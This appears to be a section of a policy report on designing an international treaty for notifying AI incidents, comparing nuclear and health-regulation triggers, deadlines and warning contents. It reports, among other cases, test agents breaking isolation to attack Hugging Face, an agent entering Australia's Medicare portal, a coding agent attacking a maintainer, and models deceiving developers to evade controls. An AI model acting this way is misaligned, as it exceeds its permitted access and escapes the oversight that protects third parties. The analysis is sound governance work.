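The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) appears to have left this method in place. Gomez and colleagues, writing seven months after the amendments took effect, describe the same four diseases and two-out-of-four rule. But they cite the 2005 regulations, so the amended annex is the better source of exact wording for anyone who wants to copy the instrument.

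The list removes states' discretion where hesitation would be most dangerous, but it can include only dangers that people already know. The questions cover the rest, and they apply to a surprisingly wide range of events. American notifications up to 2011 included an oil spill and contamination of the blood thinner heparin, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

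No single question decides whether an event must be reported, so an official may have to report one that is unusual and likely to spread even if it has not yet done serious harm. This approach would suit AI incidents, where the earliest sign of trouble may be strange behaviour that has hurt nobody. The trade question would work less well for AI, because the answer depends on how other governments are likely to react.

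### How consistently officials applied the four questions

A trigger made of questions works only if officials in different countries answer them in roughly the same way. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested this in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011). They sent ten short invented scenarios to 193 national contact points, and 142 replied between November 2009 and January 2010. For each scenario, the officials answered the four questions and decided whether the IHR required notification. Seven public health experts did the same independently, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of them gave it.

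The officials were good at recognising events that called for a warning. Between 76% and 91% of them agreed with the experts on each of the five scenarios that the experts judged notifiable, which included a SARS-like pneumonia that had killed health workers. But only 42% to 60% agreed on the four scenarios that the experts would not have reported, which included a rise in dengue cases and a group of accidental burn and blast injuries. The median official identified four of the five notifiable events correctly but only two of the other four.

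In the remaining scenario, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, 78% of the officials would have notified the WHO, but the experts could not agree among themselves. The disease affects livestock and very rarely infects people. Haustein and colleagues suggest that Annex 2 may not be clear enough about animal diseases.

The officials disagreed most on the question about international spread. Excluding the polio scenario, which needed no questions, there were 36 combinations of question and scenario. On ten of these, fewer than 60% of the officials chose the most popular answer, and five of the ten concerned spread. This is a concern for anyone drafting a reporting trigger for AI incidents, because the risk of spread is probably harder to judge for a misbehaving AI agent than for pneumonia.

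Many officials also ignored the two-out-of-four rule, with 64% making at least one decision that contradicted their own answers. These contradictions affected 15% of all assessments. In the nine scenarios where the rule applied, 71% of assessments had two or more yes answers, but officials called only 66% notifiable. Their departures from the rule may often have been sensible, because applying it strictly would have lowered the median official's score on events that did not need reporting from two out of four to one out of four, without significantly improving detection of events that did.

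The study was a paper exercise, so no health minister was pressing for delay. Officials who knew the WHO would see the results may also have wanted to look conscientious. The WHO paid for the work and employed two of the five authors. Still, the answers show how trained people apply the questions without political pressure. Agreement with the experts was somewhat higher among those who used the instrument more often, so regular exercises might help. In a later survey, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 76% of respondents who had notified the WHO said they had based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2.

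### What AI laws already count as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. In the summary by Gomez and colleagues, the incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

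SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" by both what the model did and what happened afterwards. The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of property damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

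Gomez and colleagues find three faults in these definitions. The most serious is that they generally require confirmed harm. A company can discover that somebody has copied its model's weights, but it usually cannot see what the thief does with the copy. By the time anyone traces an injury to the theft, it is too late to contain the model. SB 53's deception clause is an exception, since it requires no injury. In Europe, the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also reduces the problem. It calls for signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that their model was involved. The criticism therefore applies more to the text of the AI Act than to what companies following the code will report.

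They also object that both laws judge incidents one at a time, so a hundred small frauds by the same faulty agent may each fall below the threshold. EU rules for banks and other financial firms instead require a firm to add together computer failures that occur within six months and share an apparent root cause, and to report them as one major incident if the total is large enough.

The third fault is that officials cannot test some of the thresholds under time pressure. Gomez and colleagues point to the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, which sets a legal standard that engineers can hardly apply during an incident. They want regulators to agree on measurable substitutes beforehand. This is reasonable, but hard to do consistently. Their own framework requires escalation when somebody steals a model that would give "significant uplift" to misuse, which is not a measurable threshold either.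 The nuclear trigger also relies on a judgement of significance.

Their account of SB 53 describes the clause on stolen weights in two ways, sometimes as covering only death or bodily injury and sometimes as covering property damage too. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the theft would count only under the broader version. A drafter who wants to use the Californian definition as a precedent should therefore quote the statute itself.

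A treaty that required states to report every theft of dangerous AI model weights would achieve little in a country where companies had to tell the government about such thefts only after a death.

### The eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues, most of whom work with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, propose a flowchart instead of a single definition. They began with 27 candidate criteria and kept eight. An assessor applies the eight in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs an international response, "alert" means sending information or an offer of support, and "discard" means no international action, though a national authority may still follow up.

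| | What the assessor decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | If clearly not, discard; if in doubt, keep and investigate |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | The framework excludes no field |
| 3 | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the system? | If any is true, escalate at once |
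| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? | If so, assess them together |
| 5 | Has harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Does the spread of harm across borders require international action? | Escalate or alert |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Was there a near miss that could recur in other systems? | If so, alert; otherwise discard |

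Criterion 3 works like the IHR's always-notify list. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado explain that these cases leave little time to intervene and that nobody can see the whole path from the event to the harm.

For criterion 4, the assessor looks back about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, 60 days for incidents with similar uses or affected groups, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different companies' models. A company can usually recognise only shared technical causes by itself. Finding the other patterns requires a central body that sees reports from several companies, which is a reason to have a treaty's receiving body do more than relay reports.

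For permanent harm, the assessor estimates $D$, the share of the situation before the incident that nobody can restore, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). The assessor makes separate estimates for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, repairing its technical state and repairing society. Since the true values are unknown at first, the decision uses $D_{\text{ceiling}}$, the worst case compatible with the first reports. The reasoning, which comes from environmental economics, is that an official can downgrade an incident later but cannot recover the options lost by treating it as minor. Starting from the worst case makes sense, and a treaty could adopt that principle without using $D$. Putting a number on lost public trust seems less useful.

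Two of the criteria would cover far too many incidents if officials applied them literally. Criterion 6 requires the assessor to escalate any incident with confirmed harm in two or more countries, even if the harm is too slight to meet criterion 5. A popular chatbot probably causes some small harm in two countries every day. Criterion 3 covers any system whose developer cannot confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down, which includes every open model that somebody has downloaded. A treaty would need to limit criterion 6 to harm above some level of severity, and criterion 3 to systems acting outside the control of whoever is running them.

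### The trial on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten documented cases, then changed details of each case to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state use Anthropic's Claude for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, create sexualised images of real people, including minors, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
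| Signs of severe mental distress among about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian network seeds AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
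| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Half the cases reached the top outcome, and several of those are continuing harms with no clear beginning. Neither the nuclear nor the health trigger was designed for such harms. The two Russian cases also show a limit of company reporting, because intelligence work, journalism and outside audits of chatbots exposed the campaign, and nothing in the developers' own systems had pointed to it.

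Some outcomes do not follow obviously from the rules. Assessors are supposed to keep an incident when AI's role is in doubt, yet they discarded the ricin case. Nobody had identified the coding agent's operator or underlying model, so it is hard to see who could have confirmed that the agent could be shut down. A strict reading of criterion 3 would therefore have required escalation. The alert seems more sensible than escalation, but it suggests that the assessors were using judgement the flowchart does not record.

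That is a problem mainly because the people who designed the framework also applied it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider group. Nobody has yet tested these criteria the way Haustein and colleagues tested those of the IHR. Before any treaty adopts such an instrument, it would be worth sending the same ten cases to officials in many countries and comparing their answers.

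### Near misses

The nuclear trigger covers a release that is likely but has not yet happened. Once the operators have regained control and a release is no longer likely, the duty to report seems to lapse, even if an identical reactor across the border has the same defect. The state may still report the event under Article 3.

International aviation rules go further, requiring both mandatory and voluntary reporting systems that treat near misses as important data. Accident investigators work on the principle that their purpose is prevention, not blame, which Gomez and colleagues consider essential to getting enough reports. They find no binding AI law that requires a company to file a report for a near miss alone. Under the European code of practice, information about near misses may reach the authorities only in a report on a serious incident or an update to a company's safety documents.

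Criterion 8 would trigger an alert if the averted harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers' systems. It is meant for cases like the exposed Moltbook database. Researchers got into it in under three minutes and found some 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which are credentials that programs use in place of passwords.

A binding duty of this kind between states would be difficult to apply. Officials would have to estimate how bad an event that never happened would have been, when health officials already disagree about the spread of diseases that do exist. Experts working for the OECD could not reliably separate near misses from other hazards, so they put both in one category. But making the reporting of all near misses voluntary, as the Frontier Model Forum prefers, would leave out some of the most important warnings. An agent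 that escapes its developer's control and is caught before doing damage is only a near miss if incidents are judged by harm. A treaty could therefore require notification of a few kinds of event whether or not harm follows, and invite states to report other near misses in a clause like Article 3.

### Military systems

The AI Act excludes systems used for military, defence or national security purposes, but covers them when they are also used for other purposes. SB 53 excludes lawful activities of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusion, because they want every severe incident to remain visible. Their trial nevertheless discarded the Israeli targeting systems, a case they describe as a test of excluding military uses. They concede that in practice military incidents would go through existing defence channels.

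A treaty that covered military AI without limits would probably lose the states whose membership matters most. The nuclear compromise excluded weapons from the binding duty to notify, and a warhead is easy to tell from a power station. The same AI model, however, can write software for a bank and plan cyber operations for an army. If a treaty exempted all military systems, a government could avoid an awkward notification by citing a defence contract.

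It would be better to exempt deliberate military operations but require a state to give a warning if one of its military systems escaped control and could damage civilian computers abroad. The warning need not reveal what the system was for, and warnings of other military accidents could stay voluntary. The American-Soviet agreement of 1971 covered nuclear weapons accidents, which are more sensitive.

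### Too many notices or too few

The health instrument is designed to allow many false alarms. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* measured how many there would be in practice. An investigator applied the instrument's four questions to past outbreaks of emerging diseases, and three experts decided which outbreaks had been of international concern. The instrument identified 95.6% of those outbreaks but correctly excluded only 38% of the others. The experts judged 35.5% of the outbreaks it marked for notification to be of international concern, so there were almost two false alarms for every true one.

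Unnecessary notices are a minor problem while there are few notices overall. The United States had 24 events on the WHO's secure website by December 2011, more than four years after the regulations took effect, and half of them concerned influenza. Haustein and colleagues likewise saw no great problem with unnecessary notices as long as the volume stayed low.

An AI instrument could be just as accurate and still produce far more false alarms. The three percentages imply that about a quarter of the outbreaks in the study were truly of international concern. If only one AI incident in fifty were of international concern, an instrument with the same accuracy would produce about 32 false alarms for every true one. One in fifty is an illustration, since nobody knows the real proportion. But widely used AI systems often fail in small ways, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection, had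 recorded more than 750 incidents when researchers reviewed it in 2024. Contact points that received dozens of false alarms would soon stop reading the warnings carefully.

Missing a real event could do much more harm, which argues for accepting some noise. The noise also matters less if most notices require no action. Gomez and colleagues' distinction between alerts and escalations is useful here, since a duty officer can read an alert on the next working day, whereas an escalation should wake people up. Similarly, a notification under the IHR does not declare an emergency. An AI treaty could reserve its urgent channel for incidents that are on a short always-notify list or meet a demanding cross-border test, and send everything else through a routine channel.

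### The Hugging Face attack under the three approaches

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking abilities attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

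Under a nuclear-style trigger, testing a frontier model would be a listed activity, and agents acting outside their test environment would count as a release. The United States would have had to notify other states only if the release could matter for their safety. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, but people in many countries run software downloaded from Hugging Face. If the agents could have altered files there or reached foreign users' data, the United States would have had to notify the states concerned, possibly nearly every state. If the agents could reach only Hugging Face's internal systems, it might not have had to notify any.

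An IHR-style instrument would automatically require notification if loss of control were on its always-notify list. Otherwise, an official would have to apply the four questions. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company was certainly unusual in July 2026, so one more yes would be enough to require notification. The attack might count as serious, though it killed nobody, and it might carry a significant risk of spread. Judging by the Haustein study, officials in different countries would probably disagree most about the risk of spread.

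The result of applying the eight criteria depends on when the assessor applies them. On 20 July, criterion 3 required escalation until OpenAI could confirm that it was able to stop the agents. After that, the assessor would consider the pattern of similar break-ins by other AI agents, then severity and spread. Confirmed harm to users in two countries would require escalation again. Without such harm, the most likely result is an alert under criterion 8, because other companies test agents in similar ways.

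| Approach | Result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style trigger | Probably notify | Evidence that nobody abroad could be affected |
| IHR-style, with loss of control on the list | Notify | Nothing |
| IHR-style, with the four questions only | Probably notify | Disagreement about seriousness and spread |
| Eight criteria, before control is confirmed | Escalate | Confirmation that OpenAI can stop the agents |
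| Eight criteria, after control is confirmed | Probably alert | Severe harm, or harm in two countries |

The answer is different again under SB 53, as Gomez and colleagues describe it. Nobody died or was injured, so the clause on loss of control would not apply. The deception clause might, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test counts as such a test.

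The approaches differ most in the days before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Until 20 July, the American government would have had no listed AI activity to connect with the break-in, so a nuclear-style duty could hardly have started. An assessor using the eight criteria could have kept the case open while looking for signs of AI. Only the IHR-style questions could have required a warning as early as 16 July, since an official can call an event unusual and likely to spread without knowing its cause. A treaty should therefore let an incident's effects trigger the duty to warn, with later messages addressing whether an AI system caused it.

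## Setting the deadline, from a company's first sign to a foreign government

A government can recognise a reportable event and still warn other states too late to help them, so a duty to notify needs a time limit as well as a trigger. The nuclear and health treaties set that limit in different ways, but both mainly regulate what a state does once it knows of the danger. With AI, a company will usually know first, and most of the delay can occur before any government hears of the incident.

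### "Forthwith", and 24 hours

The Early Notification Convention requires the first warning "forthwith" and the fuller information "promptly". The Centre for International Law text sets no limit in hours for either. The IAEA keeps the working procedures in a separate operations manual for contact points, which it can revise without amending the treaty.

A government with a 24-hour limit can hold a warning for 23 hours and still be on time, whereas "forthwith" allows no such delay. However, lateness is harder to prove under "forthwith". The Soviet silence of two and a half days fails on any reading, but a government that waited eight hours while its engineers checked their instruments could make a decent case that it had complied. A ruling would also take a long time, because states in a dispute about the Convention must first consult each other, and only after a year without a settlement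 can one of them turn to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of both procedures when it joins.

The IHR use numbers. A state should be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, and it must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. People often add these together as a 72-hour rule, but the two limits have different legal weight. The 24 hours are in Article 6, the duty to notify itself, and the amended text from the Council of the EU keeps them. The 48 hours are in Annex 1, which lists the capacities a country must build. A state that spends a week on its assessment has shown that it lacks one of those capacities. It has not missed the Article 6 deadline, which only starts when the assessment is finished. (A separate 24-hour limit applies when the WHO asks a state about a report from another source.)

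In the UK, the contact point has 24 hours to write a formal notification explaining the assessment, get the health ministry to sign it off, and send it, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. The assessment takes place before the 24 hours begin, and if the event is in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, officials there take part. None of this is unreasonable, but a ministry that wanted to wait could delay either the assessment or the sign-off, and only the sign-off has a firm deadline.

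### Which moment starts the clock

A time limit can start when the event happens, when somebody first notices it, or when somebody finishes assessing it. The starting point can matter more than the number of hours allowed.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a foreign network on day 0. On day 20, an engineer at the company that runs the agent notices odd traffic in the logs. On day 32, the company concludes that its agent was responsible. If the company has 24 hours from this conclusion to report the incident, it can wait until day 33. If it has ten days from the engineer's discovery, it must report by day 30, three days earlier despite the longer limit.

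Starting the 24 hours at the break-in would be stricter still, but they would run out on day 1, nearly three weeks before anyone knew about it. Nobody can comply with such a rule, so regulators would either punish honest companies or stop enforcing it. The nuclear treaty can tie its reporting duty to the accident because reactor operators normally notice at once when something goes badly wrong.

Five governments tried to change when the deadline in the health regulations starts. In the proposals that WHO (2023) compiled for the negotiators, Russia and Malaysia wanted each state to assess an event within 48 hours after its contact point received information about it. India, New Zealand and the United States proposed almost the same thing. The Article 6 that governments adopted in 2024 contains neither version. Both versions would have covered only part of the delay, because they would have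 left out the time a hospital or province took to tell the contact point. The AI equivalent is the time a company stays silent about an incident.

Companies can abuse any starting point for the deadline. They can put off concluding that an incident occurred if the clock starts with that conclusion, and they have a reason not to look for incidents if it starts with detection. The RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI, contained a good compromise in the version that the state's legislature passed in June 2025. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it or learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. Lawmakers later amended the act, but the phrase is still worth copying. An investigator can use logs and internal messages to check when a company had such facts, and the company cannot avoid the deadline by leaving its inquiry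 unfinished. A treaty could use the same test for the government's own deadline. It could also start the company's clock whenever an outsider, such as the owner of a hacked system, tells the company about a suspected incident, since the outsider then has a record of the date.

### How long companies have

Private companies own many nuclear plants too, but their reporting deadlines are short. In the United States, a plant's operator must tell the federal regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency, while laws on AI mostly allow companies days to report an incident.

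The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within 2 days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, where the incidents most relevant to a warning treaty are likely to start. It requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. Companies that have signed the voluntary code of practice have 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

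California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours, and the report can go to any suitable authority, including the police. China's limits are the shortest. Operators of critical infrastructure there have one hour to report a serious enough cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have four. These rules cover cybersecurity incidents whether or not AI was involved, so they would apply to an AI agent that broke into a Chinese network but probably not to a model that helped somebody design a weapon.

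| Rule | Company's time limit | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | Binding, but mostly without effect until the high-risk rules apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Binding and in force |
| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
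| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | In force since November 2025 |

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, kept Article 73's reporting periods but moved some providers' reports from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July, so Article 73's deadlines will apply to few systems until then.

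*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the site of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes a single international limit of about 72 hours and argues that this would match existing practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. The comparison is loose for nuclear power and public health, because the nuclear convention sets no limit in hours and the 72 hours in the IHR combine two separate periods for governments. Still, 72 hours is a defensible middle course for companies. It is a fifth of the time California ordinarily allows, but enough to find out roughly what happened.

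### Laws with no deadline at all

Most countries have not yet set a deadline for reporting serious AI incidents. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined AI laws, guidance, strategies and bills in jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. They left out the United States and China, and their data run to 30 July 2026. They checked whether each duty to report a serious incident specified who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens to anyone who fails to send it.

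They found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of report. Most name a recipient but leave the trigger, the period or both undefined. Only six contain a definite time limit:

- two Indian cybersecurity guidelines, each with six hours
- a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in the courts, with 72 hours
- Article 73 of the AI Act, the Omnibus provision that carries its periods over, and the code of practice

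The others use words like "promptly" or "timely", borrow a time limit from another set of rules, leave it to a later decision or don't mention time. Nineteen of the 27 set no consequence for failing to report. Only three have both a time limit and a consequence: the Brazilian resolution and the two provisions of binding EU law that contain time limits.

Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Two of them, France and Germany, are directly subject to EU law. The other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force for model providers to report serious AI incidents.

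They argue that a duty with no stated period cannot be breached, because no report ever becomes late. That goes a little too far. A regulator could surely show that three months was not "without undue delay", just as nobody would say that the Soviet silence met a duty to notify "forthwith". But such wording is little help against a delay of two or three weeks, which could still defeat the purpose of a warning.

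Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reach a similar result using a different method in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. They and their contributors used public information up to the end of August 2026 to score 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The two studies use different samples and definitions, so their figures can't be combined, but both suggest that an AI treaty would bind many governments that have no reliable way of hearing about incidents at home.

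Some of those governments could use reporting channels that already exist in other fields, as India, Israel and South Korea do. South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector ask firms to report immediately when an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has occurred or may occur. Covering possible incidents is unusual, but the guidelines are voluntary and apply to one industry. The general weakness of borrowed channels is that a reporting rule triggered by data leaks or power cuts may not apply to an AI incident that causes neither.

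### Adding up the delay

The time between an incident and a foreign government's first knowledge of it is a sum:

$$D = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{company}} + t_{\text{assess}} + t_{\text{notify}} + t_{\text{relay}}$$

Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time until the company notices the incident, $t_{\text{company}}$ the time until it tells its government, and $t_{\text{assess}}$ the time the government needs to decide whether the event meets the treaty's trigger. The last two terms are the time to send the notification and, if it goes through an international body, the time for that body to pass it on.

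California's ordinary limit of 15 days, plus the IHR's 48 hours for assessment and 24 hours for notification, adds up to 18 days. A foreign government would therefore be warned 18 days after detection if everyone used the full time and the relay were instant. The warning would arrive after 4 days with a company limit of 24 hours, after 6 days with New York's 72 hours, and after a little over 3 days with China's four hours. These are the latest lawful times, and a frightened company or government may move much faster.

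In the 18-day case, the company's reporting period makes up five-sixths of the delay, so an hour saved by the government hardly matters. Once companies have to report within 24 hours, the government accounts for three of the four remaining days, and its assessment becomes the obvious thing to cut. An always-notify list makes this possible, because an official who finds the event on the list has nothing further to decide. If the company and the government each had 24 hours, the warning would go out within 2 days of detection.

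The formula still leaves out a step that matters in the United States, which is getting reports from state governments to the federal government. Reports under SB 53 go to a California state office, which does not conduct foreign relations. The office may forward them to the federal government, but it has no obligation or deadline to do so. New York's law will also send reports to a state authority. A treaty that bound the United States would need a federal reporting law or a rule that state offices forward reports within hours.

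Relay is the easiest delay to keep short. The IAEA must pass on nuclear notifications forthwith, and the WHO must inform other states as soon as possible, although neither has a limit in hours. States that warn each other directly avoid this delay, provided that somebody answers. The amended health regulations, set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), require national and WHO contact points to be reachable at all times, and states must confirm their contact details every year. An AI treaty could copy these rules almost word for word.

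Sometimes a government institute will see an incident before the company does. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. In such a case the total deadline no longer includes the company's period, and the government's period should start when its own testers have reason to believe that something has gone wrong.

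### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The exact day in August when OpenAI became aware greatly affects how much of the delay came from detection. If it became aware on 1 August, detection had taken 44 days and another 40 passed before Australia knew. If it became aware on 31 August, detection had taken 74 days and only 10 more passed. Detection therefore accounts for between 52% and 88% of the total. The table shows what deadlines could have changed, with the IHR's three days for the government added to each company limit.

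| Days from the access on 18 June until Australia knew | If OpenAI was aware on 1 August | If OpenAI was aware on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 84 | 84 |
| Latest lawful warning with a 15-day company limit | 62 | 92 |
| Latest lawful warning with a 24-hour company limit | 48 | 78 |

A 15-day limit might not have warned Australia any sooner, because if OpenAI became aware on or after 23 August, Australia heard within the 18 days that such a system would have allowed. The 24-hour limit would have brought the warning forward by at least 6 days and perhaps 36. Even with that limit, Australia could have gone 48 to 78 days without a warning, because no reporting deadline starts until somebody notices the incident.

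No AI law clearly imposed either limit in this case. The access injured nobody, as far as is publicly known, so SB 53's clause on loss of control would not have applied. For Australia, Schwab and colleagues found only soft-law guidance that AI providers should report incidents.

At Chernobyl, detection was immediate and the government caused all of the delay, so a treaty requiring states to notify was the right remedy. In the Medicare case, even a perfect treaty between the American and Australian governments would have begun to work only after most of the delay had occurred.

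Drafters who want to shorten the longest delay, the time before a company detects an incident, have to regulate detection as well. They could oblige states to make their companies record what agents do on outside networks and check the records at fixed intervals. If OpenAI had reviewed every agent's outside connections weekly, and the review had caught this one, it would have known by about 25 June. With a 24-hour limit for company reports, Australia could then have heard by the end of June. It is generous to assume that the review would have caught the connection, because a company running huge numbers of agents has to pick out one improper connection among very many ordinary ones.

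A narrower duty may be more realistic. A company that finds its agents have broken into one outside system could be required to search its records for other break-ins within a week. OpenAI had known since 20 July that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. If a search had found the Medicare access by 27 July, and the warning had then taken the four days of the faster chain, it would have arrived on 31 July, after 43 days instead of 84. It is not public whether OpenAI's records would have allowed this. Still, such a search needs no new technology for constant monitoring, and it starts when a company has the best reason to look.

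### Early and uncertain, or late and accurate

A shorter deadline makes the first warning less reliable because the company has less time to investigate. The company may blame the wrong AI agent or misjudge how far the agent got, and a false alarm can lead a hospital abroad to disconnect its computers unnecessarily.

A rough calculation helps to show when early notice is worth this risk. Let $p$ be the probability that the incident is real and serious, $B$ the harm that an early warning prevents if it is, and $C$ the cost of a false alarm. Warning at once is better than waiting when

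$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If an early warning would prevent twenty times as much harm as a false alarm would cause, a government should send it when the probability that the incident is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the two harms are equal, it should wait until the incident is more likely than not to be real. These figures are invented, and no government will have good estimates during an incident. But they suggest that a state should not wait for certainty when an agent may still be loose in a network, and that it can investigate first when the danger has passed and the other state has little left to protect.

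Each false alarm also does more harm as false alarms become more frequent, so early notice works best for a short list of grave events.

An early notice can also mislead by being too reassuring. China's first notice of SARS in February 2003 was better than nothing, but a report followed within days that the outbreak was coming under control. Other governments needed the March corrections as much as the first notice.

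For this reason, it makes sense to give the first warning and the fuller account separate deadlines. The nuclear convention requires the first "forthwith" and the second "promptly", with updates "at appropriate intervals". Article 73 of the AI Act allows a company to send an incomplete first report and finish it later. The European code of practice calls for an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The sequence is sound, but four weeks between updates is much too long for a foreign government with an active intruder in its systems.

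An AI treaty could give companies 24 hours from a reasonable belief that an event on the always-notify list has occurred, and governments another 24 hours to pass on whatever the company has told them. A second message would be due 72 hours after the first, to confirm, correct or withdraw the warning. For other events, the government would keep its 48 hours for assessment. The first message would not require companies to understand the incident, which many will object, often rightly, takes more than 24 hours. In the Medicare case, a one-sentence warning that an agent appeared to have entered the portal on 18 June would have been enough for the portal's operators to search their logs and look for the weakness that let it in.

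Companies and governments will send such messages only if an honest mistake does them little harm. India's guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents in which a report carries no threat of a penalty, and an Indian committee on AI in finance recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that left out penalties on purpose. Leaving them out seems right for a first warning with a 24-hour limit. Penalties fit better where a company withheld evidence it already had, or never sent the second message.

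## What the warning says and who may see it

A government with only a day to send its first warning needs to know in advance what to include. The Early Notification Convention specifies a few facts for the first message and a longer list for later ones. An AI treaty could do the same, but an AI warning can cause harm if the wrong person reads it.

### What a nuclear warning contains

The first message need only cover what happened, when and where. Article 5 of the Convention (Centre for International Law text) then lists what the state must send promptly afterwards, as far as it has the information:

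- the time, place and nature of the accident
- the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the general characteristics of the release, such as its quantity, composition and height
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
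- how the release will probably behave over time

Most of the listed information helps a neighbour work out where the danger is going, which the Swedes had to do from their own air filters and wind calculations in 1986. States have to report much less about what went wrong inside the plant. They can give an "assumed" cause, and they have to explain it only as far as it bears on the release across the border.

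Later messages must cover the emergency's "foreseeable or actual termination", so the sender must give other states an all-clear as well as a warning. Drafters of an AI treaty should copy this, because a hospital that has disconnected its computers needs to know when it can reconnect them. They could also follow the IHR, which, in the text from the Council of the EU, require a notification to include any health measures the state has taken in response.

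### Contact points and portals

A contact point under the IHR must answer at all hours. It must also, as UKHSA quotes the rule, pass information to the "relevant sectors of the administration" in its own government and collect their input. An AI treaty needs the same rule, since a warning that reaches a foreign ministry at night is useless if nobody there can reach the water company. For many governments, the best contact point would probably be the team that already handles computer emergencies.

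Lists of contacts go out of date quickly. In 2022, 146 National Focal Points (74%) confirmed or updated their details and about 50 did not, according to WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2023). WHO's regional offices test the connections every year.

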